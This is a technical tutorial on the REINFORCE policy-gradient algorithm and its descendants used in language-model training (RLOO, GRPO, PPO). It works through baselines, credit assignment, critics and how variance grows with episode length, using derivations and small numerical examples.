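# REINFORCE as a short-sighted learner: credit, reward windows and long-horizon behaviour

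## What REINFORCE is and the terms it needs

REINFORCE is a rule for learning by trial and error. The system picks its actions partly at random, receives a number that rates the outcome, and then makes highly rated actions more likely. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named the rule and proved its main property. REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient method, and researchers use close relatives of it to train today's large language models.

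Whether such a rule is short-sighted, meaning that it favours a small gain now over a larger one later, depends on which rewards enter each update. Explaining this requires a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning the rule belongs to.

### Basic terms

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces reinforcement learning with a thermostat that has to keep a room near 70°F. At each step the thermostat reads the temperature and takes one of two actions, switching the heater on or off. It then receives a reward, a number that is 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A half-trained thermostat might choose "on" with probability 0.9 at 65°F and 0.2 at 72°F. Learning means changing the policy's parameters, the adjustable numbers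 that determine these probabilities (in a neural network, the connection weights).

An episode is the stretch of interaction after which the designer totals the reward and restarts the system or updates the policy. It could be a day for the thermostat or a game for a chess program. The return is the sum of rewards that the learning rule credits to an action or to a whole episode. Some designers discount it, shrinking each reward by a fixed factor for every step of delay. An action's reward window is the period whose rewards can enter the update for that action. Heaters take time to warm a room, so if the window for switching on at 6:00 closes at 6:01, the comfortable temperature at 6:30 doesn't affect whether switching on at 6:00 becomes more likely.

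The designer wants parameters that give a high expected reward, meaning the average over all the chance involved in the situations, the actions and the rewards themselves. Write $\theta$ for the parameters and $J(\theta)$ for the expected reward. The gradient $\nabla J(\theta)$ lists how steeply $J$ rises as each parameter increases, and it points in the direction of steepest climb. Gradient ascent takes a small step that way and then repeats:

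$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla J(\theta)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Computing the gradient exactly requires knowing how reward depends on every possible action, but the learner has only the rewards for the actions it tried. REINFORCE therefore uses a random estimate of the gradient that is correct on average.

A learner's own updates form the inner loop. Sometimes there is also an outer loop, a slower optimiser that selects or changes learners by their results. For example, an engineer might train twenty thermostats with different settings and, at the end of each week, copy the best one over the worst. The two loops can have very different reward windows, here perhaps a minute for the thermostats' updates and a week for the engineer's selection.

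### The 1992 rule

Williams was writing about networks of units that produce their outputs at random, with probabilities set by their weights, and that all receive the same reward signal. After each trial, every weight $w$ changes by

$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(r-b)\,e$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $b$ is the baseline, a reference value subtracted from the reward. The last factor, $e$, is the derivative, with respect to $w$, of the log-probability of the action taken. Williams called it the "characteristic eligibility"; it is now usually called the score. REINFORCE is an acronym for this product, "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". Lambert suspects that the name came first and the phrase was fitted to it afterwards.

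The score gives the direction to move the parameters to make the action more likely. The parameters move in that direction if the reward is above the baseline, and in the opposite direction if it is below. Williams required the learning rate to be nonnegative and to depend only on the weights and time. He also required that the baseline not depend on the action just drawn, though it may depend on the input or on past rewards, so it can be a running average of earlier rewards.

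Why this product should have anything to do with the gradient of expected reward is not obvious, but the derivation is short. Let $D(x)$ be the probability that the environment presents input $x$, let $\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$ be the probability that the policy responds with action $a$, and let $R(x,a)$ be the average reward for that pair. Then

$$J(\theta)=\sum_x D(x)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid x)\,R(x,a)$$

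Only the policy depends on $\theta$. The inputs come from the environment, and once the action is fixed the parameters have no further effect on the reward. Differentiating therefore gives

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_x D(x)\sum_a R(x,a)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$$

The inner sum runs over all actions without weighting them by how often the policy takes them, so the learner cannot yet estimate it by acting and averaging. The chain rule supplies the missing weights, because $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. Substituting this in,

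$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_x D(x)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid x)\,R(x,a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\,\big]$$

The right-hand side is the average of reward times score over the learner's own experience, and a single trial gives one sample of it. The logarithm also corrects for how often each action comes up. Since $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, an action the policy takes one time in a hundred is weighted a hundredfold when it occurs.

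The baseline drops out of the average. The probabilities of all actions sum to one whatever the parameters are, so

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)=\nabla\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid x)=\nabla 1=0$$

The score averages to zero, and it still does when multiplied by a factor that does not depend on the action. Subtracting $b$ therefore changes individual updates but not their mean.

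Williams proved the result for whole networks as Theorem 1. If every weight has the same learning rate, the average update equals $\alpha\nabla J$. If the rates differ, the average update may point in a different direction from the gradient, but their inner product is never negative, so the update never points downhill on average. When all the rates are positive, the inner product is zero only where the gradient is zero.

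The learner needs no model of its surroundings. In Williams's account, the rule measures how variations in a unit's behaviour correlate with variations in reward. The update does not distinguish an action that caused a reward from one that merely came before it, and only averaging over many trials separates the two.

### One update in numbers

A simple example is a policy with one parameter $w$ and two actions, A and B. The probability of A is the sigmoid $p=1/(1+e^{-w})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as $w$ increases and equals one half at $w=0$. The score is $1-p$ when the learner takes A and $-p$ when it takes B. A always gives a reward of 3, B always gives a reward of 1, the learning rate is 0.2, and $w$ starts at 0.

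With a baseline of zero, drawing A changes $w$ by $0.2\times3\times0.5=0.3$, which raises the probability of A from 0.5 to about 0.574. Drawing B instead changes $w$ by $0.2\times1\times(-0.5)=-0.1$, which lowers the probability of A from 0.5 to about 0.475.

| Action drawn | Probability | Reward | Score | Change in *w*, baseline 0 | Change in *w*, baseline 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
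| B | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Average | | 2 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The average change equals the step size times the slope of expected reward. Expected reward is $3p+(1-p)=1+2p$ and its slope in $w$ is $2p(1-p)=0.5$, which multiplied by the step size of 0.2 gives 0.1. With a zero baseline, though, taking B, the worse action, made B more likely because its reward was positive. The policy improves on average only because drawing A moves $w$ further than drawing B does. With a baseline of 2, halfway between the payoffs, both draws move $w$ towards A by the same amount. This leaves the mean update unchanged and, in this example, removes all the noise.

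The difference can decide where learning ends up. Williams discussed a case like this, a single unit with two outputs and rewards that are always positive. Without a baseline, the parameter takes a biased random walk. A few early draws of B make further draws of B more likely, and the learner may settle on B for good. Any baseline between the two payoffs prevents this, since every step then goes towards the better action. Theorem 1 holds either way, because it concerns only the average direction of the next step. Williams had no general proof of convergence and reported that simulations tended to end in local optima, where every small change makes things worse although a better policy exists further off. So a REINFORCE learner can get stuck on an inferior action even when, as in this example, there is no later reward to neglect.

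### Immediate reward and unchanging inputs

Williams's 1992 paper mainly considers tasks with immediate reward, where the most recent input and output determine the reward. The one limited exception is an episodic version of the rule, in which a whole run of actions shares one reward. For delayed rewards more generally, Williams noted that a common approach was to combine an immediate-reward learner with a critic, a separate component that learns to predict future reward. When reward is immediate, a one-step window includes all the reward an action affects, so the learner faces no trade-off between immediate and later reward.

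Williams also assumed that the environment draws inputs and rewards from distributions that don't change over time, with each input independent of what came before. Otherwise, the expected reward could depend on the time and the system's history, and there would be no single $J(\theta)$ to maximize. This assumption is why $D(x)$ does not depend on $\theta$ in the derivation above.

Lambert's thermostat violates it straight away. Running the heater at 6:00 changes the temperature that the policy reads at 6:30, so how often each temperature comes up depends on the policy. If $D_\theta(x)$ now stands for those long-run frequencies, the gradient of average reward has an additional term,

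$$\sum_x \nabla D_\theta(x)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid x)\,R(x,a)$$

which measures how the policy's behaviour changes the situations it will face. The one-step rule leaves this term out. It goes on making updates as if the temperature at 6:30 had nothing to do with the heater. The assumption matters later, because short-sighted and far-sighted behaviour come apart most clearly where a learner's actions shape what it meets next.

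### Descendants in language-model training

Training a language model on single answers closely resembles the 1992 setting. The prompt is the input, the complete answer is the action, and one reward arrives at the end. Prompts come from a dataset and, as Lambert points out, the answer does not determine the next prompt. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, write several of the current methods as one algorithm with different baselines. A baseline of zero gives plain REINFORCE, and a learned critic's prediction gives an actor-critic method. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several answers to each prompt and uses the mean reward of the others as each answer's baseline, which adds no bias to the update. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, also compares answers within a group, but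 its standard form departs further from the 1992 rule. It divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which adds a small bias according to *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and it reuses samples from a slightly older policy, with limits on how far each update can go. The older PPO (proximal policy optimization) has similar limits and a learned critic. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, call both PPO and GRPO modern variants of REINFORCE, although they also derive the group-based update without assuming that the samples come from the current policy. RLOO is therefore REINFORCE in the strict sense, while PPO and GRPO are modified forms that still multiply the score by an advantage estimate (how much better an answer did than the policy's average for that prompt).

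## How credit is shared out within an episode

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and receives a reward only when the answer is complete. In many tasks like this, the learner takes a series of actions, and only some of them affect the eventual reward. The credit assignment problem is to work out how much each action contributed. REINFORCE assigns credit crudely in any one episode but correctly on average.

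### One reward for the whole episode

Williams extended REINFORCE to episodes of $k$ steps that end in a single reward $r$. The learner adds up the scores of its actions as it goes along. When the reward arrives, every weight changes by

$$\Delta w=\alpha\,(r-b)\sum_{t=1}^{k}e_t$$

where $e_t$ is the score of the action at step $t$. This takes one running total per weight, so the learner doesn't have to store the episode.

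All the scores share one multiplier, $r-b$. If a chess program wins, its blunders get the same multiplier as its best moves. Williams described this as "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times" and gave it as the reason episodic REINFORCE had been especially slow in simulations. The resulting changes in probability aren't uniform, though, because the score depends on how likely the action was.

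Williams's Theorem 2 extends the guarantee of Theorem 1 to this rule, with $J$ now the expected reward of an episode. The proof uses a separate copy of the network for each step. Together the copies form one large network that acts once, so Theorem 1 applies to it. The copies all use the same weights, and by the chain rule the gradient for a shared weight is the sum of the gradients for its copies, which is why the rule contains a sum of scores.

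OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial chapter on policy optimization, reaches the same result through the probability of a whole episode. Let $\tau$ stand for the full sequence of inputs $x_t$ and actions $a_t$. Then

$$P_\theta(\tau)=p(x_1)\prod_{t=1}^{k}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid x_t)\prod_{t=1}^{k-1}p(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,a_t)$$

Taking the logarithm turns the products into sums. The environment's probabilities $p$ don't contain $\theta$, so they vanish on differentiation, and $\nabla\log P_\theta(\tau)$ is just the sum of the scores. The argument used earlier for a single action then gives

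$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\,r\sum_{t=1}^{k}e_t\Big]$$

The learner therefore needs no model of how its actions change later inputs, but those changes still affect its update. If 6:00 and 6:30 fall within one episode, the thermostat's update includes the heater's effect on the temperature at 6:30, because the rule differentiates the probability of the entire sequence.

Language-model training fits this description closely. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, Han and Hu (2026) model an answer as an undiscounted episode. The input at each step is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the reward is zero until the answer ends. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so REINFORCE makes the same update whether the designer treats the whole answer as one action or each token as a separate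 action.

Uniform credit seems harder to justify when the episode is a long task. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) reports that agents that browse the web or write software routinely produce more than 100,000 tokens per episode. If such an agent makes one wrong tool call at its third turn and fails, dozens of correct later actions receive the same penalty as the mistake.

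### A three-action episode

A small example shows why this doesn't ruin learning. The learner chooses A or B three times, then receives a reward of 3 if its first choice was A or 1 if it was B. The other two choices don't affect the reward. Each step has its own parameter, $w_1$, $w_2$ or $w_3$. All three start at zero, so the policy chooses A half the time and the eight possible episodes are equally likely. The score is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, the learning rate is 0.2, and the baseline is zero.

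| Actions | Reward | Change in $w_1$ | Change in $w_2$ | Change in $w_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| A, A, B | 3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| A, B, A | 3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| A, B, B | 3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| B, A, A | 1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| B, A, B | 1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| B, B, A | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| B, B, B | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Average | 2 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |

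In every row the irrelevant parameters move as far as the relevant one. But A and B at step 2 are followed by the same rewards equally often, and the same is true at step 3, so the changes to $w_2$ and $w_3$ cancel. Choosing A first brings a larger reward, so $w_1$ changes by 0.1 on average, the same as in the earlier example with a single action.

The pushes also cancel when the two actions aren't equally likely. If the policy takes A at step 2 nine times in ten, A's score is 0.1 and B's is −0.9, so nine small pushes towards A balance one large push towards B. The cancellation is exact only as an average over episodes from an unchanged policy. A real learner updates after a limited number of episodes, so its irrelevant parameters drift randomly.

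### Correlation in one episode, cause on average

Policy-gradient methods credit an action with whatever follows it. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) compares this to the fallacy *post hoc ergo propter hoc* ("after this, therefore because of this"). In its example, Alice plays soccer with strangers. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan is very good and scores the winning goal. With a reward of +1 for a win, the update makes all of Alice's actions in that game more likely, including her mistakes. Over many games with different teammates, lucky wins follow her good and bad decisions alike, so their effects cancel out and leave the difference her own decisions make.

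Han and Hu point out that the average update is the covariance between reward and score, since the score has mean zero. In REINFORCE, this covariance is better evidence of cause than covariance usually is, because the policy draws its action at random given the input, as if each episode were one case in a randomised trial. No hidden feature of the environment can therefore influence both the draw and the reward.

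One of Zhang's examples shows what goes wrong without that randomness. A hidden coin flip determines the action, and the observed reward is always 1. These records are equally consistent with the action raising the average reward by a half or lowering it by a half, so no amount of such data reveals even the sign of the effect. If the policy instead chose its action at random, independently of the hidden coin, the two possibilities would soon produce different rewards.

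The *post hoc* criticism is therefore fair for a single update but not for the average. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) lists giving zero credit to actions with no causal effect as a desirable property of a credit method, and REINFORCE has this property only in expectation.

### Crediting an action only with later rewards

Some tasks pay a reward $r_t$ at every step. The simplest extension of Williams's rule multiplies all the scores by the total return, but this credits actions with rewards that came before them. The usual remedy is to multiply each score by the reward-to-go, the sum of rewards from that step to the end of the episode:

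$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\sum_{t=1}^{k}e_t\,G_t,\qquad G_t=r_t+r_{t+1}+\dots+r_k$$

Dropping the earlier rewards leaves the average update unchanged. By the time the policy draws its action at step $t$, any earlier reward $r_u$ is a fixed number. The score still averages to zero given everything up to that moment, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e_t\,r_u\mid x_t,\text{past}\big]=r_u\,\mathbb{E}\big[e_t\mid x_t,\text{past}\big]=0\qquad(u<t)$$

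The dropped terms have zero mean but non-zero variance, as OpenAI notes, so they contribute nothing except noise.

*On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations* (Siboni, 2026) gives another derivation, in which past rewards never appear. The reward at step $u$ depends only on the first $u$ steps, so one can treat it as the final reward of a shorter episode. The gradient of its expected value is then $\mathbb{E}[r_u(e_1+\dots+e_u)]$. In the sum of these expressions over all $u$, $e_t$ multiplies exactly the rewards from step $t$ onwards. Williams suggested something similar in 1992, treating the episode as $k$ overlapping episodes that all begin at the first step, but omitted the details.

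In the three-action example, reward-to-go changes nothing because the only reward comes after all three actions. If the environment instead gave the same 3 or 1 immediately after the first action, the second and third actions would have a reward-to-go of zero, and $w_2$ and $w_3$ would stop changing. $w_1$ would change as before. Giving the reward later adds noise to the other parameters, but it doesn't reduce the credit the first action gets.

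### The policy gradient theorem

In 1999 Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved a general formula for the gradient that makes the role of later rewards explicit. It uses the action value $Q(x,a)$, which is the expected return from taking action $a$ in situation $x$ and following the current policy from then on. For undiscounted episodes the theorem reads

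$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_x d(x)\sum_a Q(x,a)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$$

where $d(x)$ is the expected number of visits to $x$ in an episode.

This looks like the one-step formula with $Q$ in place of the immediate reward $R$. It has no term for the policy's effect on how often each situation occurs, even though $d$ depends on the policy. The omission does no harm here, because $Q$ already includes the rewards available in the situations an action leads to.

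The proof starts with $V(x)$, the expected return from situation $x$, which is the average of $Q(x,a)$ over the policy's actions. A small change in $\theta$ alters $V(x)$ directly, by changing the action probabilities at $x$, and indirectly, by changing $Q$. But $Q$ is the immediate reward plus the expected $V$ of the next situation, so the indirect change is the expected change in $V$ at the next situation. Applying the same split at each later step leaves only direct changes, one for each visit to a situation, and adding them up gives the theorem.

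REINFORCE doesn't know $Q$. It uses the reward-to-go it actually received, which equals $Q$ on average.

### Baselines

A baseline that doesn't depend on the action also leaves the average update unchanged in episodes. In the three-action example, subtracting 2 from the final reward makes $w_1$ rise by 0.1 in every episode. The changes in $w_2$ and $w_3$ shrink, but they are still +0.1 or −0.1.

The group-mean baseline in GRPO breaks the condition slightly, because the mean includes the answer's own reward. Han and Hu show that this is harmless, since with $G$ answers per prompt the update is $(G-1)/G$ times the leave-one-out update. A group of four, for example, gives a step three-quarters as long in the same direction. A more serious problem arises when the answers come from a slightly different policy than the one being trained. Engineers then reweight the samples and often clip the weights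 to limit noise. With clipped weights, the weighted score no longer averages to zero, so adding a constant to every reward can change the average update.

A baseline may use information that arrives after the action, provided the action didn't affect it. Mesnard and colleagues apply this to Alice's game. Her play doesn't affect Megan's skill, so a baseline can account for that skill once the game has revealed it. The expected result is then close to a win, so Alice's mistakes get almost no credit for it.

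In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) trained a separate network to predict a four-billion-parameter language model's reward from each partial answer, and used the predictions as the baseline. In one version, the network also received information hidden from the language model, such as the solved grid of a Sudoku puzzle. This version did best in all four experiments, with the largest gain on Sudoku. Each experiment had only two or three runs per method, but the result is informative because the extra information could help only by reducing noise.

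Williams had noticed that the baseline influences where learning ends up, and this influence isn't only due to noise. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) compared baselines that gave the same average update and variance. They mostly used the natural policy gradient, a variant that enlarges the updates for unlikely actions, on a choice between three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0. Some runs with the lower baseline settled permanently on the action worth 0.7, while all fifteen runs with the higher baseline found the best action. As in Williams's two-action case, a low baseline lets early draws reinforce themselves, which Chung and colleagues call committal behaviour.

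*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) measures a learner's commitment to an action by how fast the other actions would lose probability if the learner kept drawing that one. It suggests that reducing this commitment may matter more than reducing variance.

### Critics and the advantage

The natural baseline is $V(x)$ itself. Subtracting it from $Q(x,a)$ gives the advantage,

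$$A(x,a)=Q(x,a)-V(x)$$

which says how much better an action is than the policy's average in that situation, given how the policy acts afterwards. Multiplying the score by the true advantage gives the same average update as the full return, with almost the lowest possible variance according to Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*.

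Nobody knows the true advantage in a realistic task, so designers train a critic, usually a neural network, to predict $V$. What a bad critic does depends on how the designer uses it. Subtracting its prediction from the actual reward-to-go is an ordinary baseline, and even wildly wrong predictions leave the average update unchanged. But the critic can also replace rewards that haven't arrived yet. The one-step estimate of the advantage is

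$$\delta_t=r_t+V(x_{t+1})-V(x_t)$$

It uses one actual reward and a prediction of the rewards after it, a practice called bootstrapping. This typically reduces noise greatly, but if the predictions are wrong, the average update is generally wrong too.

In the three-action example, an accurate critic predicts 2 before the first action, then 3 after A or 1 after B, while a poor critic predicts 2 throughout. The table gives the average change in $w_1$ and, as a measure of noise, the standard deviation of the changes.

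| Multiplier of the score | Average change in $w_1$ | Noise in $w_1$ | Noise in $w_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward | +0.1 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| Final reward minus poor critic's prediction | +0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Final reward minus accurate critic's prediction | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| One-step estimate, accurate critic | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| One-step estimate, poor critic | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

In the last row, the learner learns nothing about the first action, the only one that matters. The critic predicts 2 both before and after that action, so $\delta_1$ is always zero and the late reward never affects $w_1$. Until the critic improves, this learner ignores delayed consequences even though there is no discounting.

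Generalized advantage estimation, introduced by Schulman and colleagues, blends the two uses of the critic using a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=0$ it gives the one-step estimate, and at $\lambda=1$ it uses all the actual rewards, with the critic only as a baseline. In 1999, Sutton and colleagues thought a learned value function was probably essential for fast learning, but language-model training has largely moved to group baselines without a critic. Venkatraman and colleagues brought the critic back but kept $\lambda$ at 1, advising against lower values for language models because they introduce bias.

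### Late rewards count in full

The advantage also shows exactly how REINFORCE weighs early rewards against late ones. Schulman and colleagues split it up by delay. Their response function,

$$\chi(l)=\mathbb{E}[r_{t+l}\mid x_t,a_t]-\mathbb{E}[r_{t+l}\mid x_t]$$

is the amount by which an action changes the expected reward $l$ steps later, compared with what the policy would get on average. The undiscounted advantage is the plain sum $\chi(0)+\chi(1)+\chi(2)+\dots$ up to the end of the episode. In the three-action example, choosing A first has responses of 0, 0 and 1. If the environment paid immediately, they would be 1, 0 and 0, with the same sum.

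With undiscounted reward-to-go over the whole episode, REINFORCE gives late rewards the same weight as early ones, but gives no weight to rewards that arrive after the episode ends. It will therefore learn to give up a small reward now for a larger one later in the episode. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 immediately, while action B gives a reward of 3 at the end of the episode and nothing before then. Starting from even odds with a learning rate of 0.2 and no baseline, sampling A moves the parameter 0.1 towards A, and sampling B moves it 0.3 towards B. The average change is 0.1 towards B. It would be the same if the reward of 3 came a thousand steps later in the same episode, although noise from the steps in between would make it harder to detect.

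How the policy acts afterwards does affect which choice the update favours, though. Suppose B leads to a reward of 5 at the end, but only if the learner later chooses C, which the current policy does one time in ten. B is then worth 0.5 on average and A is worth 1, so the average update favours A, although choosing B and then C would give five times as much reward. Once the policy chooses C more than one time in five, the update favours B. Until then, the learner takes the immediate reward because its current policy would usually miss the later one, however soon it came.

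## Why long episodes give a weak learning signal

On average, the undiscounted REINFORCE update gives late and early rewards the same weight. But a real learner has a limited number of episodes, and longer episodes make learning harder even without discounting, for three reasons. First, each additional action adds noise to the update. Second, if success takes many right choices in a row, even the average update can be too small to learn from. Third, the update values an action by what the current policy does next, so it undervalues actions that only a better policy could exploit.

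### Noise from every action

Suppose the earlier three-action example had 98 more irrelevant choices, making 101 in all. With the baseline of 2, every episode still moves the first parameter by 0.1 towards A, the better action, but it also moves each of the other 100 parameters by 0.1 up or down at random. Together, the random changes form a vector of length $0.1\times\sqrt{100}=1$, ten times the length of the useful change.

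Noise is a bigger problem in a neural network because all the steps share the same weights. If a single weight controlled all 101 choices, its average change would still be 0.1, but with a standard deviation of 1. The learner would have to average 100 episodes to reduce the noise to the size of the signal. With 401 choices, it would need 400 episodes.

The general calculation is just as short. Let $C$ be an upper limit on the average squared length of a score, and suppose that $r-b$ lies between −1 and 1. For an episode of $k$ actions,

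$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|(r-b)\sum_{t=1}^{k}e_t\Big\|^2\le\mathbb{E}\Big\|\sum_{t=1}^{k}e_t\Big\|^2=\sum_{t=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}\|e_t\|^2\le Ck$$

The equality holds because each score averages to zero given everything before it, so products of different scores average to zero too. The variance of the update therefore grows at most in proportion to $k$. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) states this bound for tasks with one final reward between 0 and 1. If every step gives such a reward, the return can reach $k$, its square can reach $k^2$, and the standard bound becomes proportional to $k^3$.

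Wei and colleagues also work out what the noise does to the direction of an update. They divide the variance of a one-episode update by the squared length of the average update and call the result the noise scale, $\nu$. If the method is unbiased, the cosine of the angle between an update from $B$ episodes and the true gradient is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

A cosine of 1 means the update points in exactly the right direction, and 0 means it is perpendicular to that direction. In the 101-choice example with separate parameters, $\nu$ is 100. One episode gives a cosine of 0.1, a hundred episodes give 0.71, and a thousand give 0.95.

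### Linear or exponential growth

Researchers disagree about how fast the noise grows with episode length. *Agentic ESOpt* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives nearly linear growth by assuming that the return correlates only weakly with any single action. *Learning from Own Solutions* (Shan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) states that the variance grows exponentially over hundreds of tokens without discounting, but doesn't derive this. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also states that the variance can grow exponentially, because any later mistake can turn a good episode into a failure, so the same action is followed by different final rewards in different runs. Zhang denies that there is a universal law based on length alone, since the variance also depends on the baseline, on how the scores vary together and on which episodes occur.

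A single reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, however long the episode is, so the exponential claim is wrong about the variance itself, provided the scores stay bounded. *The Variance of Thought* (Li, 2025) shows that in a deterministic environment this variance is a sum of contributions from individual choices, each measuring how much the options at that point differ in expected return. Later mistakes can therefore make the final reward uncertain, as Jiang and colleagues argue, but its variance cannot exceed 1/4.

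The scores may not stay bounded, though. Jiang and colleagues point out that over many rounds of tool use, a language model can drift towards rare tokens, which can have very large scores. $C$ then rises with episode length, and the variance grows faster than linearly.

The variance can also grow more slowly than linearly, because an action adds noise only if the policy chooses it at random. If the model nearly always takes the same action at some step, the score is nearly always close to zero. Zhang's caution is therefore right, although the same survey estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse with 100 turns than with one. Under linear growth, the variance rises a hundredfold but the standard deviation only tenfold.

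Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, argue that how much whole-episode credit weakens the learning signal depends on the share of turns that affect the return, which they call decision density. A coding agent's choice of which file to patch matters, but whether it then runs one failing test or the whole test suite may hardly change its chance of success. Under whole-episode credit, such routine turns add variance in proportion to their number but nothing to the average update. With a perfect critic, their advantage is zero, so they add no variance either.

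Under their assumptions, turn-by-turn credit gives a higher signal-to-noise ratio than whole-episode credit, by a factor proportional to $\rho^{-1/2}$, where $\rho$ is the decision density. If ten decisions matter, lengthening the episode from 100 turns to 500 multiplies this factor by $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2. Pernot and Retault tested the formula in an artificial environment where they could set the density, and it explained 99.9% of the variation over a fifty-fold range. They treat it as an upper limit for real tasks, because real critics make errors and few turns are perfectly routine.

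Long episodes also make GRPO's group baseline less useful, because it stays fixed while the chance of success changes during the episode. Suppose an agent starts with a 50% chance of success, and a failed search lowers it to 10%. From there, the mean square of $r-b$ is 0.25 with the original baseline of 0.5. It would be 0.09 with the correct baseline of 0.1, and only 0.1 with no baseline. In a multi-turn search task, Jiang and colleagues found that this mismatch could get worse as they allowed more turns.

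None of these effects makes the noise grow exponentially when rewards and scores are bounded. But the noise can still grow exponentially relative to the signal, because the signal can shrink.

### When the average update almost vanishes

Suppose a learner receives a reward of 1 only if it makes $k$ right choices in a row, and any wrong choice ends the episode with no reward. At first it chooses correctly half the time at each step, so the expected reward is $P=2^{-k}$. With no baseline, a failed episode leaves the parameters unchanged, while a successful one multiplies each score of 0.5 by the reward of 1. The table shows the resulting change in each parameter, before multiplication by the learning rate.

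| Right choices needed | Chance of success | Average change | Standard deviation | Deviation ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 0.016 | 0.087 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.00049 | 0.016 | 32 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.0000005 | 0.00049 | 1,024 |

The noise falls as the chain gets longer, but the average change falls much faster. The ratio of noise to average change is about $1/\sqrt P$, so the learner needs about $1/P$ episodes to detect the signal, and that number doubles with every added choice. Wei and colleagues' linear bound on the noise scale doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the gradient stays above a fixed minimum length as episodes get longer.

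Li analyses the same kind of chain from the standpoint of a single choice. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy chooses correctly at this point, and $P'$ the probability that it then gets everything after it right. The right choice has an advantage of $(1-p)P'$. To estimate this advantage from complete runs with a signal-to-noise ratio of one, the learner needs about

$$\frac{1-P'}{(1-p)^2P'}$$

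runs that take the right choice. If $p$ is one half and the policy gets each of ten later choices right half the time, this is about 4,100 runs. If it gets each of them right nine times in ten, seven or eight runs are enough. The number of later choices is the same in both cases, so the cost depends on how reliably the policy makes them.

Restarting many times from the same choice doesn't avoid this problem, since each restarted episode still succeeds only if all the later choices go right. A critic can avoid it by bootstrapping from one step to the next, but Li shows that its prediction errors must then be small relative to the true chance of success. If that chance is 0.001, an error of 0.01 hides any difference between good and bad choices.

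Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that the gradient can vanish even when a wrong choice only costs time. Their environment is a chain of $k+2$ states with four actions. One action leads a step forward, the other three lead a step back, and the only reward is at the far end. If the policy chooses the forward action less than a quarter of the time in every state, it steps back more than three times as often as it steps forward and almost never reaches the reward. For long chains, the length of the gradient is then at most

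$$\left(\tfrac13\right)^{k/4}$$

With $k=600$, this is below $10^{-71}$, although the policy's return is at least 75 below the best possible. Many higher derivatives are just as small, so methods that use the curvature of the expected reward would not easily improve the policy either. The theorem concerns exact gradients, so the result doesn't depend on sampling noise. It uses a discount factor of $k/(k+1)$, but over $k$ steps this only shrinks a reward to about 37% of its value, which can't explain an exponential effect.

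How hard the chain is depends on the learner and on where episodes begin. Agarwal and colleagues point out that algorithms that explore systematically can solve it with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with its length. If some episodes began near the far end, the learner would find the reward there and could then learn to reach it from further back.

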